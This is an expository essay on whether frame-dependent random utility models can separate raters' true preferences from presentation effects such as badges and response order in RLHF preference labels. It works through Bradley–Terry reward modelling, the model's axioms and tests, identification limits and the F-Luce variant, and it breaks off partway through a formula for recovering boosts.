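# Separating preference from presentation: can frame-dependent random utility models recover what raters value?

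## What is a preference label, and what counts as its presentation?

Companies that build AI assistants train them partly on comparisons. A person, or another AI system acting as a judge, sees a prompt and two or more candidate responses and picks the best one. The record of that pick is a preference label, and whoever gives it is the rater. Training on these labels is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is useful because, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one, and nobody knows how to write a formula for "good".

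A rater's pick can depend on more than the responses themselves, such as which response came first, whether one had a "recommended" badge, or how the question was worded. Economists see the same problem in shops, where a "best-seller" banner increases sales without changing the product. Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025), in *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, model people who maximise a utility that rises when an option gets a favourable display like this, and give conditions under which observed choices could have come from such people. Their examples are from retail, but applied to preference labels, the model might separate what raters prefer from the effect of presentation on their choices. How well it can do so depends a good deal on how the labels are produced.

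### One label, from screen to score

De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, collected labels from three raters on each of 1,000 pairs of responses. In one item, a user wants "interesting flavorings" to mix into beef patties. Response A mentions mayonnaise and mustard, then discusses using mayonnaise as a weapon. Response B suggests a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. Asked which response is more helpful, one rater chose A.

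Training normally keeps only a label from this episode, which records that the rater chose A over B for this prompt. De Langis and colleagues also recorded how raters read, by blurring the text and making raters uncover it with the mouse. Raters re-read something in 54% of trials, most often the response they ended up choosing, and they tended to skip the later parts of responses.

Many interfaces collect more than a choice between two responses, but most of the extra detail is discarded before training. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. Lambert notes that the usual practice, there and elsewhere, is to reduce such scales to "chosen" and "rejected". In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of assistants that remember their users, raters saw Response A and Response B side by side and had five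 options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". Of 821 usable judgments, 148 were ties. The researchers fitted their model to 291 clear preferences and left out the ties and slight preferences.

The next step is the reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the score r. To get from picks to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. For responses a and b to the same prompt:

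P(rater chooses a over b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))]

The log-odds that the rater picks a are r(a) − r(b). If the current scores are 1.20 for a and 0.35 for b, the difference is 0.85, which gives a 70% chance that the rater picks a. Equal scores would give a 50% chance.

Training adjusts the scores to make the observed labels as probable as possible. Each label for a raises the score difference in proportion to the probability the model gave b (here 0.30), and each label for b lowers it in proportion to the probability the model gave a (here 0.70). If 70 raters in 100 choose a, the upward adjustments total 70 × 0.30 = 21 and the downward ones 30 × 0.70 = 21, so the difference stays at 0.85. For a single pair with plenty of labels, the fitted score difference is therefore the log-odds of the observed share. In this sense, *From Approximation to Emergence*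 (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Adding 100 to both scores changes none of the predicted probabilities, because they depend only on the difference.

In practice, no pair gets close to 100 labels. With three raters per pair, the observed share can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. The reward model compensates by using one large network to score every prompt and response, so labels on one pair inform the scores of similar ones. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) describes a typical reward model, a 72-billion-parameter language model with a linear layer on top that outputs the score, trained for a single pass over human comparisons. The developers then use the score as a proxy for quality and train the assistant to produce responses that score well.

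The score in the formula depends on the prompt and the response, but not on how they are displayed. If raters picked response a partly because it came first, that influence ends up either in the scores or in what looks like random noise. In *Lecture 8* of a course on the same material, Lambert lists the interface and the framing of the comparison among the things that a reward model combines into one number, along with helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the rater's culture.

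### What a share of choices could mean

Bradley–Terry is one of a family of models called random utility models. These models assume that on any given occasion the rater has a definite ranking of the responses and picks the top one, but that the ranking varies randomly between occasions. The probability of choosing response a is the total probability of the rankings in which a comes first. Bradley–Terry is the case where each response's utility is its score plus an independent random term drawn from the Gumbel distribution.

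In *Moderate Utility*, He and Natenzon (2023) distinguish two readings of the randomness in choice. Econometricians who study demand take the probability of choosing a to be a proportion of a population, so 70% means that 70 people in 100 prefer a, each with a fixed ranking. Psychologists and experimental economists take it to describe one individual whose choices vary, so 70% means that this person picks a seven times out of ten. Cheung and Masatlioglu's model allows both readings.

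One-off labels can't show whether each rater has a fixed ranking, but repeated labels can, because a rater with a fixed ranking would give the same answer every time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days, with their old answers hidden, and preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). Agreement was 74% where the original preference was "much better" and 59% where it was "slightly better". A rater who picks one response 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, would also agree with their earlier self 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Ten people is a small sample, and some of the disagreements may be moves to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, the population reading, in which each rater has a fixed ranking, cannot fully explain these raters' answers.

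If 30 raters in 100 firmly prefer b, a reward model that scores a higher overrides a minority's preference. The same split can also arise when every rater leans mildly toward a, and then the higher score for a matches everyone's preference. These two cases cannot be distinguished from the labels as usually stored, with one per rater per pair.

It is also unclear whether either reading applies. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They accept that an annotator who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. But they name two other cases that a random utility model does not distinguish from this one. The rater may have no preference at all and answer because the task demands an answer, or the choice may vary with features such as surface wording or presentation order,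 which a reward model should not learn. A model that includes frames is meant to address the second case, and it requires both a definition of frames and a record of them.

### Frames and framed sets

The term "frame" comes from Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008), which defines it as observable information that is irrelevant to the rational assessment of the alternatives but still affects choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and an online shop's default option. They warn against applying the term to information that is relevant to a rational assessment.

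That warning is hard to apply to preference labels. A "fact-checked" badge on a medical answer is evidence if the rater has reason to trust whoever put it there, so under the strict definition we would have to settle whether the rater has such a reason before we knew whether the badge was a frame. It is easier to work with a looser definition, in which a frame is any feature of the display that can change while the responses stay the same, whether or not it also informs the rater.

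Lambert's textbook lists several biases in preference data: raters may favour long answers, certain formatting habits, flattery, or a strong opening. None of these is a frame, even under the looser definition, because shortening a response or removing its bullet points produces a different response. A rater who likes bullet points therefore has a preference about responses.

Cheung and Masatlioglu make the idea precise with a framed set, F, which contains the options that carry the frame on a given occasion. With two responses, a and b, F may be empty or contain only a, only b, or both. A response x is worth u(x) to a rater when unframed and u(x) + v(x) when framed, where the boost v(x) is never negative. The rater picks whichever response is worth most on that occasion, which may be an unframed one. Salant and Rubinstein had earlier given a similar example, in which a default option gets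 a bonus on top of its ordinary utility. The newer model lets any number of options receive the bonus at once. The share of raters who choose x when the framed set is F is written p(x, F). The frame-dependent random utility model, or FRUM, assumes that these shares are the combined choices of a population of such raters, and some patterns of shares would refute that assumption.

Three sorts of frame matter for labels, and they fit this scheme unequally well.

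*Endorsement* fits best. A badge or highlight can appear on neither response, on either one, or on both, so a lab could create all four framed sets. This is also the kind of framing Cheung and Masatlioglu mainly have in mind.

*Order* is more restrictive, because some response always comes first. If the frame is first position, F contains either a or b, never both or neither. Neutral names do not remove the order. The annotation guidelines in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) call the two texts "Report 1" and "Report 2", but instruct raters to read Report 1 in full before Report 2. Placing the responses side by side still puts one on the left. A language model acting as judge receives its input as one sequence, so it also gets one response before the other.

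Careful teams do something about order. De Langis and colleagues randomised which response appeared on the left. The researchers behind *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), who compared ratings of text and of speech, played or showed the responses one after the other and recorded which came first. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes AI judges whose scores are averages over both orders. These are good precautions, but a randomised order is still an order. Randomising makes "a first" and "b first" equally common, and no amount of it produces a display in which neither is first. (If raters lean toward the response they saw last, one has to call last position the frame instead, because the model has no negative boosts. The same restriction applies.)

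The *wording* of the question fits the notation least well, because it belongs to the whole screen and not to one response. To use the notation, one has to pick a baseline wording and say which response the alternative wording favours. A change of wording can also change the question. De Langis and colleagues had raters decide which response was "more helpful", while the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would prefer to receive. A rater who finds response a more helpful and response b more pleasant to receive can answer these questions differently without any framing effect. Even a single word can be understood in several ways. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The clearest cases are equivalent wordings, such as "Which response is better?" and "Which response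 is worse?" when there are only two responses. If a rater's preferred response changes between those, the wording caused the change.

### Seventy per cent and ten per cent

An example from Cheung and Masatlioglu, adapted here to use responses instead of products, illustrates the problem. 70% of raters choose response a when a is framed, and 10% choose it when response b is framed.

| Framed set F | With a badge | With order | Share choosing a |
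|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no badge | cannot occur | not observed |
| a only | badge on a | a comes first | 70% |
| b only | badge on b | b comes first | 10% |
| both | badge on both | cannot occur | not observed |

A reward model fitted only to labels from the "a framed" display would score a above b by 0.85. Fitted only to labels from the "b framed" display, it would score a below b by 2.20. If the two displays are equally common and nobody records which one produced each label, a wins 40% of the pooled labels and scores below b by 0.41. If a carries the frame three times out of four, it wins 55% and scores above b by 0.20. The responses and raters are the same in every case, so which response the assistant learns to imitate depends on how often each one carries the frame.

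The share of these raters who really prefer a could be 70%, if the frame on b misled those who switch to b, or 10%, if only those who choose a against the frame count. Using the average, 40%, requires a reason to think that the two frames have equally strong effects, which can't be determined from these shares alone. If the frame is a badge, the lab can remove it from both responses and collect more labels. If the frame is first position, the lab can't remove it, so any estimate has to rely on the two shares and assumptions about the raters.

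## What does frame-dependent random utility assume, and which choices would refute it?

The model starts with a single rater and a fixed set of responses to one prompt. Suppose there are three responses, a, b and c, and a badge can appear on any of them. Here are invented values of the unframed utility u and the boost v for one rater:

| Response | Unframed (u) | Boost (v) | Framed (u + v) |
|---|---|---|---|
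| a | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| b | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| c | 1 | 2 | 3 |

With no badges on the screen, this rater picks a. A badge on b raises its utility from 4 to 7, and the rater switches to b. A badge on c raises its utility from 1 to 3, which is still below a's, so the rater stays with a. With badges on all three, the utilities of a, b and c are 6, 7 and 3, and the rater picks b.

Cheung and Masatlioglu assume that a response's utility depends only on whether that response carries the frame, not on how many others do. They also assume that the rater's ranking has no ties and that the responses on offer stay the same from one display to the next. Only the order of the utilities matters.

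### An axiom for one rater

Nobody can observe u and v directly, so a test has to use choices alone. The test is whether those choices satisfy an axiom called Independence of Irrelevant Framed Alternatives. Suppose a rater chooses x when the framed set is F. If we remove the frame from one or more responses other than x, the rater must still choose x.

A rater who follows the utility rule will always satisfy this axiom, because removing frames from the losers can only lower their utilities and doesn't change the winner's. The axiom also implies that adding a frame to b, such as a badge, can make the rater switch to b but not to any other option.

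The axiom has two halves, one for cases where the chosen response is unframed and one for cases where it is framed. Two imaginary raters, Ida and Tom, each break one half:

| Framed set | Ida chooses | Tom chooses |
|---|---|---|
| neither | b | b |
| a only | a | b |
| b only | a | b |
| both | a | a |

Ida violates the half about unframed winners. When only b has a badge, she chooses a. Removing the badge should not change her choice, but she switches to b. To fit her choices, a would have to beat b when b has its boost and lose to b when b doesn't, which is impossible if boosts are never negative. She could plausibly choose this way if any badge makes her read more carefully and she prefers a on a careful reading.

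Tom's choices violate the half about framed winners. He chooses a when both responses have badges. He should still choose a when the badge is removed from b, but he switches to b. Framed a would therefore have to beat framed b and also lose to unframed b.

A rater choosing between two responses in four framed sets could follow any of 16 choice rules. Only six satisfy both halves of the model's assumption, and any of the other ten would refute the model for that rater.

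Cheung and Masatlioglu's Theorem 1 shows that, when the data include every framed set of up to three responses, some u and v (with v never negative) can explain a single rater's choices if and only if those choices satisfy the axiom.

A different description of the same raters makes it easier to see why three is enough. Anyone who satisfies the axiom acts as if they had a ranked list and a fallback. The fallback is the response they choose when nothing has a badge. The list contains every response whose badged version would beat the fallback without a badge, ranked from best to worst. It always includes the fallback itself. The rater picks the highest response on the list that has a badge, or the fallback if none does. For the rater in the first table, the list is b, then a, and the fallback is a. Response c isn't on the list, so a badge on c never changes this rater's choice.

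Displays with a single badge reveal which responses are on the list, and displays with two badges reveal their order. But two-badge displays could produce a cycle that no ranking fits, in which framed x beats framed y, framed y beats framed z, and framed z beats framed x. If no display has more than two badges, such a cycle can occur without breaking the axiom. A display with badges on x, y and z exposes the cycle, because whichever of the three the rater chooses there loses to one of the others once the third response's badge is removed.

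Ten responses have 1,024 possible framed sets. Only 176 of these contain three responses or fewer, but no lab will show one rater the same ten responses 176 times. A single inconsistent answer also violates the axiom, and the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* often disagreed with their own earlier answers. A usable test needs to allow for choices that vary and work with labels from many people.

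### A population of raters

The population model, FRUM, lets utilities and boosts differ from rater to rater but makes no further assumption about how any one rater chooses. A choice type specifies which response such a rater would choose under every framed set. Each type makes up some share of the population, and p(x, F) is the total share of the types that choose x when the framed set is F.

There are 33 choice types for three responses, 196 for four and 9,786 for six. We observe only the shares p(x, F), not each rater's type, so we test whether any mix of types could have produced those shares.

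Some mixes are easy to rule out. If a's share goes up when b gets a badge, the model is wrong, because a badge on b can only make raters switch to b. Other failures are less obvious, as two examples from Cheung and Masatlioglu illustrate. Both concern the share of raters who choose a, out of three responses:

| Badges on the other responses | a has no badge | a has a badge |
|---|---|---|
| none | 70% | 80% |
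| b only | 45% | 65% |
| c only | 45% | 65% |
| b and c | 10% | 40% |
| *Lowest share the model allows with b and c framed* | *20%* | *50%* |

In the column where a has no badge, the numbers look at first like what we would expect if raters like badges. Fewer raters choose a as more of its competitors have badges, and the effect is the same for b and c.

The drop in choices of a when both b and c carry badges is too large. Out of 100 raters, 70 choose a when there are no badges. A badge on b alone makes 25 of them switch away from a, and a badge on c alone also makes 25 switch. If these are different people, 50 should switch when both b and c have badges. If some people would switch for either badge, fewer than 50 should. At least 20 raters should therefore still choose a, but only 10 do.

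The other ten raters must therefore stay with a when only b or only c has a badge, but leave when both do. Under the model, nobody can behave like this. Someone who leaves when both have badges chooses one of them, say b, so they value framed b more than unframed a. They would therefore also have left a when b alone had a badge.

People might well still behave like this. When b and c both have badges, a is the only response without one, and a rater may take that as a bad sign about a. This inference is sensible if someone competent assigned the badges. But it makes the value of a depend on the badges of b and c, which the model excludes. The data therefore refute this particular account of how badges work, without showing that the raters are irrational.

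The column in which a has a badge fails for a similar reason. In that column, 80 raters choose a when neither b nor c has a badge, and a badge on b alone or c alone reduces that number by 15. Badges on both can reduce it by at most 30, so at least 50 raters should still choose a, but the table shows only 40.

### The general test

These headcounts are instances of a general formula, which has one version for framed responses and one for unframed ones. The version for framed responses is the Block–Marschak polynomial, q. For a response x in the framed set F,

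q(x, F) = Σ (−1)^|B∖F| p(x, B), summed over every framed set B that contains F.

The term |B∖F| is the number of responses that have a badge in B but not in F. So we start with x's share under F, subtract its share under each set with one more badge, add back its share under each set with two more, and so on. For the framed column,

q(a, {a}) = 0.80 − 0.65 − 0.65 + 0.40 = −0.10.

For an unframed response, Cheung and Masatlioglu introduce an auxiliary polynomial, y. When x is not in F,

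y(x, F) = Σ (−1)^|B∖F| p(x, B), summed over every framed set B that contains F but not x.

With F empty, the unframed column gives

y(a, ∅) = 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10.

The alternating signs prevent double counting. To count the raters who choose a on the bare display but would switch to b if only b had a badge, and to c if only c had one, we take everyone who chooses a and subtract those who stay with a in the first case and those who stay in the second. Raters who would stay in both cases are subtracted twice, so we add them back once. Under the model, these are exactly the raters who choose a when b and c both have badges.

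In general, y(x, F) is the share of raters who choose unframed x when F is framed, but would switch to any other response outside F if it got a badge. Likewise, q(x, F) is the share who choose framed x when F is framed, but would switch to any response outside F if it got a badge. Both are shares of a population, so neither can be negative.

Theorem 2 shows that when the data cover every framed set, FRUM can explain the shares if and only if every q and every y is zero or more. With three responses, this comes to 24 inequalities.

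The headcount argument proves one direction of the theorem, that shares from such a population can't produce a negative value. The other direction is more surprising. Whenever all the values are non-negative, a suitable population exists, and the proof shows this by constructing one.

We can find a rater's complete choice type by putting badges on all the responses and asking the rater to choose one. We then remove the badge from the chosen response and ask again, repeating this until the rater chooses a response without a badge. The rater from the first table chooses b when all three responses have badges. With b's badge removed, the framed set is {a, c}, and the rater chooses a. With a's badge removed too, only c is framed, but the rater still chooses a. The answers b, a, a give this rater's complete choice type because they consist of the list (b, a) followed by the fallback (a).

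The model can be drawn as a network with one junction for each framed set. All raters enter at the top, where every response is framed. At junction F, a share q(x, F) of the population chooses a framed response x and moves down to the junction for the same set with x no longer framed. A share y(x, F) chooses an unframed response x and leaves the network. Cheung and Masatlioglu call these exits "leakages". Each path from the top to an exit is one choice type.

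Labs don't need to question anyone like this, because q and y can be calculated from the ordinary shares. The proof works because the flow into each junction below the top equals the flow out, counting leakages. This is true for any shares that add up to 100% on each display, whether or not the model is right, so only a negative flow can contradict the model. If no flow is negative, we can start at the top and divide the raters who arrive at each junction among its exits, in proportion to the flow through each. Following every path to its end gives each choice type a share of zero or more, and these shares reproduce the data.

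Dividing the flow in proportion is only one way to divide it, and different populations can usually explain the same data. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) describes Caradonna and Turansick's general method for deciding when flows through a network divide into paths in only one way. Cheung and Masatlioglu note that the method covers their model.

Both theorems come from the January 2025 version of the paper, which no journal has yet published. Masatlioglu's CV listed it as "revise and resubmit" at *Theoretical Economics* in October 2025, and Masatlioglu's web page still listed it as a working paper under review in 2026.

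### When the data are incomplete

Theorem 2 needs the shares for every framed set, which few datasets will have. Refuting the model takes much less. Suppose there is a fourth response, d, which never had a badge in the data. Then we can't calculate y(a, ∅), because the formula now includes displays on which d is framed. But we can still calculate the partial sum over the four displays we do have:

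0.70 − 0.45 − 0.45 + 0.10 = −0.10.

Under the model, this sum is the share of raters who choose a on the bare display and would leave it for b and also for c. With four responses, the sum has two terms: y(a, ∅), the share who would also leave a for d, and y(a, {d}), the share who wouldn't. If the sum is negative, at least one of the two terms must be negative, so the model fails whatever raters would have done with a badge on d. The same argument works for any number of extra responses. With ten responses, four displays out of 1,024 can be enough to refute the model.

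Passing the partial sums doesn't prove that the model fits. The model implies that the share choosing a can't fall when the only badge moves from b to a, but no partial sum compares those two displays. A complete test checks whether any values for the missing shares would make every q and y non-negative. These conditions are all linear, so a computer can search for such values. Chang, Saito and Zhu (2026), in *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models*, use this approach to test the older random utility model on incomplete data, and point out that it works for choice models in general.

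Real labels also have sampling error. If 100 different raters saw each of the four displays, the standard error of y(a, ∅) in the first example would be about 9 percentage points, and a result of −10 could easily be chance. With 1,000 raters per display, the standard error would be about 3 points, and the same result would be a convincing refutation. Preference datasets with three raters per pair have far too few raters for this test, so a lab would have to run it as a separate experiment, on a few prompts with many raters each.

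It also matters who sees which display. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) makes a similar point about ordinary choice data, where researchers usually assume, without stating it, that the options people face are unrelated to their preferences. Suppose half of all raters prefer a, half prefer b, and nobody cares about badges. An evenly mixed group sees the display without badges, and 50% choose a. If the display with a badge on b goes to a group in which 80% prefer a, then a's share rises to 80% when b gets a badge. This appears to refute the model, although every rater fits it. If the badge is shown mostly to people who already prefer b, then b's share rises and the badge wrongly appears to be the cause. Assigning the displays at random prevents both mistakes.

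### How this differs from classical random utility

In classical random utility, the menu of options varies and there are no frames. Researchers observe what people choose from menus such as {a, b}, {a, c} and {a, b, c}, and ask whether a population with fixed rankings could have made those choices. Block and Marschak showed in 1960 that this is possible only if the q polynomials, calculated from the choices across menus, are non-negative. Falmagne proved in 1978 that this condition is also sufficient. Fiorini gave another proof in 2004 using flows through a network, which Cheung and Masatlioglu extend.

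FRUM resembles the classical random utility model, but people can choose a response that has no badge, whereas they can't choose an option that isn't on the menu. This is why FRUM needs the y polynomials and its network has exits partway down. In the classical network, every path runs from the full set to the empty set and represents one ranking, so three options give six paths, compared with 33 in FRUM.

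It also means that the same numbers can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose that 65% choose a from {a, b}, 65% choose it from {a, c}, and 40% choose it from all three. These are the figures from the framed column above, now with options removed from the menu instead of losing their badges. When a is the only option, everyone has to choose it, so the classical calculation starts from 100% and not from 80%:

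1 − 0.65 − 0.65 + 0.40 = +0.10.

The frame-dependent random utility model (FRUM) can be refuted with only two responses if the lab can vary which of them carry the frame. The classical random utility model can't be refuted with two options, because any split in choices could come from people who rank them differently.

Cheung and Masatlioglu treat framed a and unframed a as two separate items in their proofs, with the framed one always ranked higher. Three responses become six items, and each display offers exactly one version of every response. FRUM is therefore still a classical random utility model, with that extra restriction on the rankings and with choices observed on only some of the possible menus.

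Preference data, including choices by AI systems, can fail the classical test. Chang and colleagues asked two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, to choose one Apple Watch to buy from each of 8,807 menus drawn from a set of 18 watches. They gave each menu to each model 2,000 times. Neither model's choices were consistent with classical random utility, and GPT-6 Luna's were further from it.

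The researchers put the watches in a random order each time to reduce the effect of position. But random order can itself cause a failure of this kind. Imagine an AI judge that values a at 3, b at 2 and c at 1, and suppose that coming first adds 2 to b and nothing to the others. This judge maximises a frame-dependent utility without ever making a mistake. Offered b and c, it always picks b. Offered a and b, it picks b when b comes first, which is half the time. Offered all three, it again picks b only when b comes first, which is now a third of the time. The classical calculation for b gives

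1 − 1/2 − 1 + 1/3 = −1/6,

so the classical test rejects this judge. Adding c to the menu made b less likely to come first, although the judge would never choose c over b. Position effects may or may not explain the results for the two language models. To find out, one would have to keep a record of the order in which each model saw the watches and test the choices with the order included, as a frame.

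## How much can be recovered when every display has been tried?

Suppose a lab has shown every possible arrangement of badges to a large group of raters, and the shares pass the test in Theorem 2. The lab then knows that some population of raters who maximise a frame-dependent utility could have produced its data, but not yet which population or how those raters rank the responses.

### One rater's ranking

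Even a single rater who never makes a mistake leaves part of this open. Take the rater who picked a when there were no badges, switched to b whenever b had one, and ignored a badge on c. Here are that rater's utilities again, next to another invented set:

| Response | Original: unframed | Original: framed | Alternative: unframed | Alternative: framed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
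| b | 4 | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| c | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 |

Both sets lead to the same choice on all eight displays. But without badges, b is worth more than c in the original set and less than c in the alternative.

According to Cheung and Masatlioglu's Proposition 1, all utilities that fit a rater's choices identify the same best unframed response, the same responses that beat it when framed, and the same ranking of those framed responses. They can differ in how they order the unframed responses below the best one, and in how they order the framed responses that don't beat it.

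This happens because a is on every screen. The rater never has to choose between unframed b and unframed c, since unframed a is better than both. There are no other displays to try, so more labels of this kind can't help.

A reward model needs the missing part of the ranking because it has to score every response, not only the best one. Sun (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argues that the scores have to put responses in the right order but that the size of the differences doesn't matter. Proposition 1 doesn't meet even this weaker requirement, because it doesn't recover the order of the responses below the top one. If an assistant's attempts during training look more like b and c than like a, the reward model has to get the order of b and c right.

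The lab can fill the gap by removing response a from the screen. Cheung and Masatlioglu keep the set of responses fixed because varying it would require far more data. *Identification in Stochastic Choice* (Caradonna and Turansick, 2026) also covers a version of the model in which responses can be absent. In that version, a rater's type is a complete ranking that includes each response in both its framed and unframed forms. Preference labels often compare two responses at a time anyway, and a lab that shows b and c together without badges will learn which one the rater ranks higher.

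### Two responses, six types

With a population of raters, there is a further problem, and it arises with only two responses. In the earlier example, 70% of raters chose a when only a was framed and 10% when only b was. Cheung and Masatlioglu's version has figures for the other two displays as well:

| Framed set | both | a only | b only | neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing a | 40% | 70% | 10% | 60% |

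These shares pass the test. Given the 70% and the 10%, the model only requires the other two figures to lie between them. Six choice types satisfy the model's assumptions, and the last column gives the range of shares that each could have in this population:

| Type | both | a only | b only | neither | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent chooser of a | a | a | a | a | 10% |
| Consistent chooser of b | b | b | b | b | 30% |
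| Frame-follower, a if both and a if neither | a | a | b | a | 20–30% |
| Frame-follower, b if both and a if neither | b | a | b | a | 20–30% |
| Frame-follower, a if both and b if neither | a | a | b | b | 0–10% |
| Frame-follower, b if both and b if neither | b | a | b | b | 0–10% |

Only consistent choosers choose a when only b has a badge, so 10% always choose a. By the same reasoning, 30% always choose b. The other 60% are frame-followers, who choose whichever response has the only badge. They differ in what they choose when both responses or neither has a badge.

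Out of 100 raters, 60 choose a when neither response has a badge. Ten of these are consistent choosers and the other 50 are frame-followers. When both responses have badges, 40 raters choose a, of whom 30 are frame-followers. So at most 30 of the 60 frame-followers choose a on both occasions. At least 20 do, because groups of 50 and 30 drawn from 60 people must overlap by at least 20. Every whole number from 20 to 30 fits all four shares exactly.

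The range matters if the lab wants to know how many raters change their choice when it puts badges on everything. The share choosing a falls from 60% to 40%. If the overlap is 30, 20 raters in 100 switch from a to b and nobody switches the other way. If the overlap is 20, 30 switch from a to b and 10 switch from b to a. So the badges could change the choices of 20% to 40% of raters.

Caradonna and Turansick trace this kind of uncertainty to a single cause, which is that shares from separate displays don't show how a person's choice on one display relates to their choice on another. For example, one frame-follower might pick a on both the "neither" and "both" displays, while another picks b on both. Replacing them with one frame-follower who picks a on "neither" and b on "both", and another who does the reverse, leaves the shares on every display unchanged. Caradonna and Turansick call this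 exchange a Ryser swap, and they prove that two populations produce the same shares if and only if a series of these swaps turns one into the other.

In the classical model, where the menu varies, choice data can leave the shares of types undetermined only when there are at least four options. Caradonna and Turansick give an example with four transport policies, in which the data allow the share of voters who are suburban commuters to be anything from 25% to 62.5%. With frames, two responses are enough to leave one number undetermined. Three responses allow 33 types, so 32 free shares, but the eight displays supply only 16 independent choice shares, which leaves 16 numbers undetermined.

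Showing the same raters both displays would reveal the overlap directly, but only if each rater has a stable type. The repeated judgments in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* give reason to doubt this.

### Choosing one population by convention

By Proposition 2, every population that fits the shares has the same values of q and y, the polynomials used in the test. In the two-response example, y(a, ∅) = 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, so exactly half of all raters choose a when there are no badges but would switch to b if b alone had one. Likewise, y(b, ∅) = 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, so 10% choose b when there are no badges but would switch to a if a alone had one. The shares leave open only how the groups described by these values overlap.

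To get a single answer, Cheung and Masatlioglu adapt an idea from Suleymanov's *Branching-independent random utility model* (2024). In the classical model, branching-independence means that once we know which options are someone's top two, for example, the order of those two is unrelated to the order of the options below them. For the frame-followers here, it means that what they choose when both responses have badges is unrelated to what they choose when neither does. Of the 60 frame-followers, 30 choose a in the first case, and five sixths of all 60 choose a in the second, so an estimated 30 × 5/6 = 25 choose a in both.

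For larger sets, the same principle amounts to dividing the raters at each junction of the network in proportion to the flows, as in the proof of Theorem 2. A type's share is then the product of the fractions along its path. For frame-followers who choose a in both cases, the calculation is

0.4/1.0 × 0.3/0.4 × 0.5/0.6 = 0.25.

Any set of shares that passes the test has exactly one branching-independent population, but the labels give no reason to prefer it to the others that fit. Caradonna and Turansick propose a different convention, swap-progressivity, which orders the types from most to least inclined toward a. Swap-progressivity also gives exactly one answer for any data that pass the test, and here that answer is 30%.

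A lab could instead rule out some types in advance. This works well when there is a good reason for the restriction. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) gives the example of gambles, where assuming that people maximise expected utility is enough to make the population unique. Pieces of text have no obvious comparable principle, and without one the restriction has to be severe. Chambers and Turansick show in *The limits of identification in discrete choice* that as the number of options grows, the fraction of possible rankings that a uniquely determined model can admit rapidly approaches zero.

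### What the display without badges already shows

None of this affects the figure a lab probably wants most, which is the share of raters who choose a when neither response has a badge. The lab observes this share, 60%, directly and without a model. A reward model fitted only to labels from this display would score a above b by ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41.

FRUM adds a test and an account of which raters the frame affects. If the shares fail the test, the lab has no basis for treating choices made with badges as unframed preferences plus a boost.

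If the shares pass, the model can show which raters the badges sway. Of the 60 raters in 100 who choose a without badges, 50 would switch to b if b alone had a badge. Of the 40 who choose b, only 10 would switch to a if a alone had one. The model gives a lab no reason to prefer going by the display without badges, which would favour a by 60 to 40, over counting only consistent choosers, which would favour b by 30 to 10, or the reverse.

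### F-Luce: two numbers for each response

Cheung and Masatlioglu also set out a much more restrictive model, F-Luce, in which every response has a weight u(x) and a boost v(x), and these determine all the shares:

p(x, F) = [u(x) + v(x)] / [u(X) + v(F)] if x is framed,

p(x, F) = u(x) / [u(X) + v(F)] if x is unframed.

Here X is the set of responses on the screen, u(X) is the sum of their weights, and v(F) is the sum of the boosts of the framed ones. The weights must be positive and the boosts can't be negative. Unlike a single rater's utilities, these numbers describe the whole group, and their relative sizes matter as well as their order.

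When there are two responses and no badges, F-Luce is the Bradley–Terry model, where u(x) = exp(r(x)). A badge on x adds ln[(u(x) + v(x))/u(x)] to its score. F-Luce is a special case of FRUM, and most FRUM populations don't satisfy it.

Two axioms describe the choices that F-Luce allows.

*Strong Luce-IIA* extends Luce's 1959 rule of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which the ratio of two options' shares doesn't depend on what else is available. If responses x and y each have the same status in framed set F as in framed set G, then p(x, F)/p(y, F) = p(x, G)/p(y, G). For example, adding a badge to c can't change the ratio of a's share to b's.

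*F-Regularity* requires that taking a badge off one response never lowers the share of another response that has no badge.

Theorem 3 applies when there are at least three responses, every share is above zero, and the data cover all framed sets of up to two responses. F-Luce then fits if and only if both axioms hold. For ten responses, that coverage takes 56 displays instead of 1,024.

### Recovering the weights

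Here are invented shares for three responses:

| Framed set | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| a only | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| b only | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| c only | 25% | 15% | 60% |

The ratio of a to b is 5 to 3 both when there are no badges and when only c has one. The other ratios are also as expected.

To recover the weights, we set each u equal to the share without badges: 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The badge on c doesn't change the weights of a and b, but it cuts their combined share from 80% to 40%. The total weight must therefore have doubled, from 1 to 2. Response c now has 60% of that total, or 1.20. It had 0.20 to begin with, so its boost is 1.00. Proposition 4 gives the general formula:

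v(x) = p(x, {x}) × [1 − p(x, ∅)] / [1 − p(x, {x})] − p(x, ∅).

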